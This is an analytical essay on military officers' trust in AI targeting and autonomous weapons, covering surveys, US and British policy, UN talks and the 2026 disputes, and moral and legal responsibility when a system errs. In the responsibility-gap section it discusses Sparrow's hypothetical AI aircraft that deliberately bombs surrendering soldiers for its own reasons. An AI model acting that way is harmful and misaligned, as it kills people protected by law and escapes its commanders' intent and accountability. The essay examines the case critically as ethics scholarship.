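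It is also unclear what officers understood by "machine oversight". Lushenko sometimes uses it for weapons that choose targets with little human supervision, and sometimes for machines that direct human soldiers. He calls machine oversight at the tactical level "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine makes the decisions and people carry them out. An officer might accept a missile-defence battery that fires by itself but object to software that tells a platoon which street to clear.

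Lushenko sums up the officers' attitudes with a prediction by Kenneth Payne of King's College London that "warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists". The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who helped introduce the minotaur comparison, similarly thinks that commands such as "win this war" are at the wrong level to hand over to AI. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, he also doubts that people in an occupied territory would warm to a soldier at a checkpoint who said a computer had told him to stand there.

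Lushenko also raises the possibility that officers might support handing some nuclear decisions to AI at the tactical level even though they did not trust it. He acknowledges that this may seem outlandish and needs far more testing. Officers' approval of AI in conventional combat is weak evidence that they would support it in nuclear decisions, because using a nuclear weapon has strategic consequences even when a junior commander fires it.

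### Support without trust

Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox", a term he had used in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (2023), written with Kreps, George and others. For that study, 1,008 Americans rated hypothetical AI systems for armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, cars and social media moderation in October 2022. Support exceeded trust in all five areas by about .05 on a 0-to-1 scale.

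The gap between the public's support and trust barely changed with the amount of human control, at .052 for manual systems, .051 for mixed control and .049 for full autonomy. A gap this steady may partly reflect the questions themselves, since support commits people to less than trust does. The officers' gap appeared mostly in one kind of warfare, so it may have a different cause.

Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare they don't prefer, because emerging Army and Navy concepts are based on machine-directed tactical warfare. In the podcast he said more firmly that senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". He also suggests that officers expect AI to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which many senior leaders regard as the key to defeating an enemy of comparable strength. The experiment did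 not test either explanation, because it did not vary the pressure to conform or the expected speed.

Lushenko did measure officers' views on competition with rivals, and those who believed that other countries' adoption of AI compels the United States to follow tended to trust the technology more. This correlation does not explain the paradox, because a belief that raises trust should narrow the gap between support and trust unless it raises support even more. Officers who thought military force necessary to maintain global order supported AI more, which fits the paradox better but is also only a correlation.

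Kreps and colleagues proposed five reasons why members of the public might support AI they do not trust: fear of missing out, a belief that benefits outweigh risks, a lack of equally efficient alternatives, optimism about future versions, and transparency. In a second experiment, all except transparency helped to account for people's attitudes. But the results for trust were nearly identical to those for support, so it is hard to see how these reasons could produce a gap between the two. The analysis also concentrated on AI that replaces human judgement in moderating social media, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment did not directly study the paradox of support without trust.

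The apparent paradox in the officers' answers may have a simpler explanation, which neither study tested. The field-grade officers Lushenko sought out would seldom be on a patrol that a machine directs, so they could think such a system useful for the Army without being willing to trust it with their own lives.

### Ordering soldiers to use a system

If a colonel can order the officer on night duty to use the program, the officer's trust in it may seem irrelevant. Soldiers follow many orders they dislike, and an army does not normally poll them before issuing equipment.

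But an order cannot easily determine how much the officer believes what the program recommends. Lushenko accepts that service members are trained to work within a chain of command, but says some may be so sceptical of AI that they "incessantly intervene" in its decisions and lose the benefit. His Brookings article *Trust but verify* adds that distrust can bring back the weakness a technology was meant to overcome, such as slow approval of targets. The officer could comply with an order to use the program and still ask for a second look at every recommendation until the twenty minutes have gone, or leave it running and work from the map.

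This reply is plausible, but Lushenko's experiments measured ratings, not what officers did with a working system, so they do not show how common such behaviour is. The reply is also strongest where the order leaves room for discretion, because a crew whose commander requires it to fire whenever the radar shows a missile has less opportunity to act on its doubts.

The people who give the order may also know less about the system than those who receive it. In *AI hits trust hurdles with U.S. military* (Axios, 2024), one expert saw staff officers experimenting a great deal but no mechanism for passing their lessons up the chain of command, and called most senior officers "extremely naive" about the technology. The two groups may even mean different things by trust. An article in War on the Rocks argues that lawyers and political appointees would define it by explainability and assurances of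 a human in the loop. It warns that investments based on that definition would do more to ensure that someone can take the blame than to give soldiers a system they can rely on in combat.

Constant intervention can also be useful. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, broke protocol in 1983 by reporting a missile warning as a malfunction. He later told the BBC that if he had passed the warning up as a real attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". A chain of command that demands reliance on a machine may silence the people best placed to notice the machine's errors. An army therefore has reason to care whether soldiers' distrust is well founded, as well as whether it slows them down.

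### Meaningful human command

Someone who approves each of a machine's actions can catch individual mistakes, but the approvals take time and need a working communications link. Hepworth and colleagues argue that the usual standard, "meaningful human control", assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who micromanage them. They propose "meaningful human command" instead.

Military doctrine distinguishes command from control. In the Australian version, which Hepworth and colleagues use, command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and covers authority over part of what subordinates do as they carry out orders. Many Western forces also profess "mission command", an approach with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates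 decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines, though they note that forces differ considerably in how they practise it even among people.

If a human had to control each action, the officer on night duty would have to approve the strike on the farmhouse. Under meaningful human command, a commander might instead assign the system a purpose, such as stopping the enemy from directing artillery in the valley until dawn. The commander would also set the area, permitted targets and acceptable risk to civilians, monitor the system's progress, and remain accountable for the results. Depending on those limits, the system might strike the farmhouse without further approval, or might be barred from striking it because a family could be inside.

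Limits set in advance let a system keep operating when an enemy jams communications and nobody can approve its actions. If well thought out, they may also protect civilians better than a hurried approval would. But the commander has to foresee the situations that matter, and the case of the fuel canisters in Zaporizhzhia suggests that a broad instruction can be badly wrong for a particular place.

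The comparison with human subordinates is also incomplete. Mission command depends on a duty to use initiative and on mutual trust, which Australian doctrine describes as the result of "shared confidence across an organisation". A lieutenant who receives a foolish order can see that it defeats the commander's purpose and call back. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Their answer to whether several principles of mission command can apply to machines is "yes and no", depending on the machine's role and context.

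A fictional scenario illustrates the proposal, but it cannot show whether soldiers would trust a system under this kind of command. Lushenko's conjoint experiment does not test this either, because no profile described a commander who sets the purpose and limits and then lets the machine act. Officers might have regarded such a system as shared control, which they trusted most, or as full autonomy, which they trusted least.

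## Laws, policies and weapons reviews

A commander who sets limits for a machine must also follow limits set by defence ministries, legislatures and treaties. Officers in Lushenko's study trusted regulated systems more, though they did not know what the regulation required. In practice, regulation consists of a few documents and the checks that officials make under them, and soldiers see little of those checks.

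### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. Under the current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the omission was deliberate because the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

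A service that wants a new autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They check that people can exercise judgement over the weapon, and that it will stop or ask its operator for input if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Testing plans must be in place, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

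For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials look at results instead of plans. They need to see tests under realistic conditions, a completed legal review, adequate training, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. The weapon needs a new review at both stages if developers later make substantial changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment.

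Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. Both kinds still need testing and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Before the policy was rewritten in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of it, confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The rewrite added a flowchart and a working group to guide applicants, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

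The directive applies only to weapons, so it may not cover the program that marked the farmhouse. It would cover the same target-finding function if engineers built it into a missile launcher. An officer who has heard that senior officials review AI weapons could therefore wrongly believe that they reviewed the program on the headquarters screen.

Soldiers see the directive's effects mostly in their training and equipment. The services must certify that operators have been trained in what a system can do. The display must clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the directive does not require reviewers to tell operators what they found, or even that a review took place. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon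 officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

Official descriptions of the directive can also mislead. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text does not contain that phrase. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already noted that the earlier version neither required a human in the loop nor banned autonomous weapons. A soldier who trusts a weapon because of the official's description is relying on an assurance that is not in the directive.

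Soldiers cannot always tell from the equipment which rules apply. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The drone thus counts as semi-autonomous because of how people use it, and a change of policy could make it autonomous without any visible change to the machine.

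In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In late September, after the deadline had passed, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that the new version was still not public.

### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

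Government lawyers usually review weapons before they are fielded. They ask, for example, whether troops can direct the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. For an AI weapon, they need engineers' test data to answer the first question, because a system that cannot tell a tractor from a tank may be unlawful in a village but acceptable in open desert.

A favourable review does not approve any particular strike. The people who plan and carry out an attack must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. Article 36 has no inspectorate, and each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. A soldier may therefore learn that lawyers approved a system without learning which uses they considered.

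The Pentagon has recently tried to speed up some reviews. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for lawyers to review counter-drone weapons generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information. According to the Pentagon's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services also may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

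Ten days may be plenty to review a gun or jammer much like one that lawyers have already examined, but it seems short for a weapon whose behaviour depends on new software, unless the lawyers followed its development from the start. The memorandum covers counter-drone systems in general, many of which use little AI, and does not change the rules for using them in operations.

### British policy and the Political Declaration

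Britain has broader written rules. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) covers military AI in general, not only weapons, so it would apply to a British version of the farmhouse program. It implements five ethical principles from a 2022 policy: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Defence organisations must assess a system's ethical risks throughout its life and appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Military lawyers carry out the Article 36 review separately. A British soldier can read the published directive but would not normally see the assessment of a particular system.

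The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have since endorsed it. Signatories commit to conducting legal reviews, having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, testing systems throughout their lives, and training personnel to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and created no body to check compliance, so it affects soldiers only through the steps their own defense ministry takes to implement it.

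### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement.

A group of government experts met in Geneva in early September 2026 to finish a text that could form the basis of a future agreement. American and Russian diplomats led about fifteen hours of late revisions, according to a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources and relayed by Segye Ilbo. The two countries each brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as other delegations. The revisions removed a requirement that AI weapons operate predictably and reliably, a duty to consider ethics, and a requirement that a human review AI-selected targets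 before an attack. The American and Russian foreign ministries did not answer the newspaper's questions.

The Washington Post observed that the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's own directive. They do on reliability, for which the directive requires extensive testing, but less so on human review, because the directive allows an approved autonomous weapon to select and attack targets without a person checking each one.

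The convention's review conference followed from 16 to 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It did not mandate them to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

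Any new rules are thus unlikely before 2028 and may be voluntary. Armed forces are moving faster. The Pentagon plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officers in Lushenko's experiment who preferred systems under international regulation were rating a hypothetical, because the only international regulation of autonomous weapons so far is the general law of war.

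### Evidence of testing or assurance of lawful use

Regulation could make soldiers trust a system because it is evidence that someone tested it. A platoon leader may expect a weapon to work, reasoning that the Pentagon would not approve one that failed its trials. Regulation could also assure soldiers that using the system is lawful. A platoon leader with no opinion about the system's accuracy may still feel better about using it if lawyers have examined it.

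A weapon's reliability is separate from its lawfulness. An old mortar may be lawful but inaccurate, while a blinding laser may hit its target accurately and still be illegal. Testing under Directive 3000.09 produces evidence about performance, whereas an Article 36 review mainly addresses lawfulness, though the lawyers need some of the same data.

Passing a review may also be weaker evidence than a soldier assumes. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims. A weapon can therefore pass every review and still have a known chance of hitting the wrong target. A soldier told only that the weapon passed does not learn how large that chance is.

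Lushenko's experiment can separate the effect of regulation from that of stated precision, but it cannot show whether officers value regulation as evidence that a system works or as assurance that it is lawful. Regulation raised trust even though the profiles already gave each system's results, which is a slight reason to think that assurance of lawfulness played a part. A survey could test the two explanations by telling some officers that an independent laboratory had tested a system, others that lawyers had approved it, and others both or neither. If only the laboratory's testing raised trust, officers would seem to value regulation as evidence. If legal approval raised trust, the reason could be a wish for protection from blame as well as concern about the law.

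### Why the public and the officers may differ

An earlier experiment on the American public seems to suggest the opposite. Kreps and colleagues varied four features of an AI system: its field of use, its autonomy, its precision and who regulated it. They attributed the differences in people's support and trust to the field of use, precision and human involvement. They did not list regulation, which suggests that it had little influence.

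The two experiments made different comparisons, however. Kreps and colleagues compared only types of regulator: government agencies, the system's developer, the two together, or the users themselves. Lushenko found an effect when comparing regulation with its absence, but the choice between American and international rules made almost no difference. Both results fit the idea that people care more about whether a system is regulated than about who regulates it, although the public survey did not test whether the presence of regulation matters.

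The public survey also averaged its results over five fields, of which armed drones were only one. The forms of regulation came largely from civilian life. Kreps and colleagues give examples such as Reddit communities that write their own guidelines. It is hard to imagine what self-regulation by users would mean for an armed drone, and some respondents may have ignored the form of regulation when it made little sense for the case they were judging.

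Officers may still differ from the public for reasons unrelated to the surveys' design. They study the law of war and have to apply it, while most civilians never need to know whether a weapon has had a legal review. Civilians can also approve of a drone without having to answer for what it does. Officers may know from experience that equipment can reach units before it is ready, and so read "regulated" as a sign that someone has tested it. The surveys can't establish which of these reasons matters. To find out, researchers would have to give soldiers and civilians the same profiles, including some with no regulation.

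### The policy disputes of 2026

By June 2026, British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. Britain's published 2022 standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" was already flexible, since it does not obviously require a person to select every target.

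In April the US military approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. The doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice, while the doctrine describes a possible future. Soldiers who hear only the official's assurance may not realise that this practice could change.

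Hegseth has also argued that the Pentagon should be free to use AI for any lawful military purpose. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* reports that Anthropic objected to unrestricted government use, including in fully autonomous weapons and AI-assisted surveillance. The Pentagon ended a $200 million contract and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, alleging unlawful retaliation. US forces had used the company's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Segye Ilbo.

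Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position a wider policy, under which national security agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as a threat to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). However, the memorandum requires testing and states that commanders remain accountable.

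A crew in battle has good reason to want a targeting system that no supplier can switch off, because even an accurate system is unreliable if it can be withdrawn during a fight. But the company that built a model may know its weaknesses better than the force that bought it. Under "any lawful use" terms, the company can no longer refuse a lawful use, so the government's own reviewers have to find those weaknesses. Soldiers therefore depend more on legal and technical reviews whose results they rarely see.

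### The case against tighter rules

Opponents of tighter rules point first to what the enemy is doing. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed a drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find and attack targets without an operator. When Russian jamming cuts Ukrainian operators off from their drones, some of those drones can choose targets by themselves. A rule requiring live human approval would keep them from attacking whenever the jamming worked. A treaty would restrain the states that obeyed it, but Russia actively obstructed even the attempt to start negotiating one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cited the Guardian.

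Delays in approving weapons can also kill soldiers, for example when a base has no defence against drone swarms because its new guns have not yet been approved. In his counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth directs officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Directive 3000.09 partly reflects this concern, since it exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review.

Even without a new treaty, the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and states have a duty to review new weapons. New rules would need definitions that governments have failed to agree on for years. A poor definition could prohibit a useful missile defence but fail to cover the headquarters software that supplies most of the targets.

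These are good arguments against some rules, particularly a requirement for live approval of every shot, but they are less convincing against regulation in general. Ukraine has more reason than most states to fear a rival's weapons, yet it was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua. Its government evidently did not think fighting Russia ruled out international limits.

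The argument about protecting troops depends on whether the weapon works as intended near them. Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft even though the Patriot was an effective weapon. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, wants AI to help identify targets, but he warns, according to the National Herald, that operators must be confident it will deliver force only where they intend. Testing and review give a force grounds for that confidence. The danger of delay is a reason to give reviewers more staff and better data, and perhaps to accept interim approvals for low-risk systems, as Hegseth's memorandum does. That danger does not show that troops are safer with an untested weapon.

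Existing law also leaves practical questions open. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. Under Directive 3000.09, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but the directive does not specify whether the swarm may then hunt for each tank separately. If the swarm does so and breaks the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. With a more precise rule, the commander would know before the launch what the approval covered.

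## Accountability and blame when the system errs

Suppose the night duty officer forwards the recommendation to strike the farmhouse, the colonel approves it, and the strike kills a family. There was no command post in the farmhouse. At least five kinds of people contributed to the deaths, and each has a partial excuse.

The officer forwarded a recommendation without seeing the evidence behind it, but had only twenty minutes to act. The colonel made the final decision, but relied almost entirely on the officer and the program. The reviewers who cleared the program may have assumed that its users would check each target. The developers wrote the software that linked the radio traffic to the house, but did not choose to attack it. Political leaders decided to fight and to buy such software, but had probably never heard of the farmhouse. Lushenko thinks leaders could face anything from censure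 to removal from office or command if a war failed because they had followed a machine's advice. A single bad strike is less likely to have such consequences for them.

If an AI program wrongly recommends a strike and people die, the moral responsibility of those who helped cause the deaths depends on what they knew and what they could have done differently. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and accept the consequences, while blame is the judgement that other people pass, fairly or not. When the program next recommends a strike, an officer may think more about the blame they expect than about what a court would eventually decide.

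### What a commander answers for

Military custom makes commanders answerable for whatever their units do. The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The commander must also have known or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution.

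The farmhouse strike may not meet the test for command responsibility, which requires a crime by a subordinate. An officer who honestly mistakes a home for a headquarters has usually not committed one. The program cannot commit a crime either, because it has no intentions, and the colonel cannot court-martial it. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the colonel had ignored repeated warnings that the program confused farmhouses with command posts, but the charge might be for the colonel's own recklessness rather than for someone else's crime.

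Writers on AI ethics often use the term "command responsibility" more loosely. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* notes that they propose it as a way to hold humans morally responsible for harm that AI causes, even if no court would convict them. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, calls the responsibilities of command "inalienable". It compares AI to a "moral car wash", because confidence scores and approval procedures can let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own. On this view, the colonel is responsible for what happened to the family even if everyone followed procedure correctly, and legal compliance does not replace the colonel's judgement.

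### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for killings by some weapons. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signaled their surrender. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error or misunderstood orders. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

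Sparrow considers holding the programmers, the commander or the machine responsible, and rejects all three options. The programmers built a machine to make its own choices, some of which they could not predict. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose this attack. In Sparrow's view, the more autonomous a machine is, the less its makers and users are responsible for what it does. Yet it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

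Sparrow's other main premise is that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why, and courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying who is responsible. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result and concludes that using them would be unethical.

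Sparrow's argument concerns machines that act for their own reasons and revise their beliefs as they learn, so it does not cover the farmhouse program. He thinks weapons that merely steer themselves to a target raise no new ethical problem, and he grants that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the gap for some time. But he expects armed forces to abandon such approval as battles speed up, because the military reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons to let them choose their targets.

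In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Michael Robillard calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If he is right, either the machine should answer for its decisions or it makes no genuine decisions and people remain responsible. Sparrow would presumably reply that such machines occupy a "grey area" between mere mechanisms and full moral agents. Young children are in a similar position, since they make choices without being fully responsible for them. But adults often have to answer for what children do, so the comparison does not show that nobody would answer for the machine.

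*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, points to existing legal doctrines for people who direct others towards criminal ends, and to the legal scholar Neha Jain's work on applying them to autonomous weapons. These doctrines seem most useful when a commander meant harm or ignored a known danger. They are less useful when everyone took reasonable care and the machine did something nobody foresaw, the case that worries Sparrow.

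Others would change who bears responsibility. *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* summarises a paper by Taylor Smith, who proposes collective responsibility when many people contribute to a result. A defence ministry could then compensate the family and withdraw the program without finding one culprit. Some philosophers suggest instead that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. The family would at least know whom to confront. But Sparrow asks for someone who can *justly* be held responsible, and accepting responsibility in advance does not give that person any more control over the machine.

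People may also disagree about how much the gap should count against a weapon that saves lives. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, optimists expect tools that detect and classify objects to reduce unintended civilian deaths. If they are right, insisting that someone answer for every death could mean accepting more deaths. Sparrow's argument from respect implies that this may be justified. Someone who cares mainly about the number of victims will probably disagree.

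### The human nearest the machine

The public may blame somebody for a failure even when nobody deserves all of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

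One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a clogging problem that helped start the accident, but early headlines blamed human error.

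In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. News reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and this one did, so under that standard only the pilots could have failed.

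A weapons review could also put the blame on the officer who uses a targeting program. If reviewers clear the program on the assumption that an officer will check each recommendation, any wrongful strike can look like a failure to check, even if the program gave the officer nothing to check the recommendation against.

Operators do not always end up in this position. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, but the technicians who ran it largely escaped blame. They had no way of seeing that it had malfunctioned, and investigators traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported it. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before its causes are known. The officer is at greater risk of being blamed than the technicians were, because a strike on a family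 could become news within hours and the officer had the option of asking for a second look.

Elish selected her cases to illustrate a concept, so they cannot show how often operators take undue blame. She also studied how the public, particularly in America, perceives fault, not how courts assign liability. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but she argues that concentrating on those mistakes draws attention away from the people who designed the controls and ignored the warnings.

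### Blame and responsibility in experiments

Zwald and colleagues used three survey experiments on a representative sample to test how the US public divides blame. They varied a weapon system's autonomy and asked how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less as the system became more autonomous. Their interpersonal trust in the system also fell, but their trust in its reliability hardly changed.

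This is somewhat encouraging for operators, because people seem to consider how little control the operator had. But an operator can still be a moral crumple zone if they receive less blame than before but more than they deserve. A fall in the operator's blame also does not show whether the rest went to the commander, the developer or nobody. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blaming one agent reduced the blame people gave the other, whether the agents were human or machine. An officer might therefore receive less blame if an early finding faults the software, and more if an early finding shows that it worked.

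The results for trust complicate the case for accountability. The public blamed operators less when systems were more autonomous, but did not trust those systems more and had less interpersonal trust in them. People may extend that kind of trust only where a human is answerable, or they may dislike machines that act alone. Because the experiments varied the machine's autonomy, which affected both blame and trust, they cannot show that either affected the other. The respondents were also members of the public who faced no blame for the strike themselves.

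Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, studied military cadets, who are closer to that position. The cadets played drone operators on a simulated battlefield and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harming others nearby. Only some trials posed a moral dilemma. The cadets completed one block without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

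In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI. Even the conservative AI had this effect, so they were not merely distancing themselves from a machine that favoured attack.

The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, meaning the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, without asking about it directly. A common way to do this relies on intentional binding. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* explains that people perceive the time between an action and its result as shorter when the action is voluntary than when it is an involuntary movement. In the drone task, the implicit sense of agency was higher in morally difficult trials than in easy ones. The fall in stated responsibility came from a different comparison, between working with AI and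 working without it, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that a soldier can feel in control of an attack while saying that the responsibility is partly someone else's.

A human superior may have a similar effect to the AI. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* cites research in which people who harmed others under orders tended to feel less responsible. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) linked work in a military hierarchy to a reduced sense of agency among junior cadets. An officer who has both a program's recommendation and a colonel's signature might therefore feel less responsible than one who has only the recommendation, though neither experiment tested this combination.

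### Being responsible and being protected

Making it clear who answers for an AI system's mistakes may make soldiers more or less willing to use it, depending on who that person is. Advocates of accountability sometimes argue that it makes them more willing, and a platoon leader may be reassured if a named general answers for a targeting program. But the general may then become reluctant to approve the program, and if the rules instead name the officer on night duty, that officer may stop using it.

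A simple calculation shows how much the answer could matter. Suppose an officer cares only about avoiding blame. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *F* the blame for following a wrong one and *R* the blame for rejecting a right one. The officer follows the recommendation if the expected blame for following it is lower than the expected blame for rejecting it:

$$pF < (1-p)R, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{R}{R+F}$$

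If following a wrong recommendation brings nine times as much blame as rejecting a right one, the officer follows it only when the chance of error is below 10 percent. If the colonel's approval reduces the officer's blame for following a wrong recommendation enough to make the two equal, the officer follows it whenever the chance of error is below 50 percent. The approval makes the officer much more willing to rely on the program, even though the officer's opinion of its accuracy hasn't changed.

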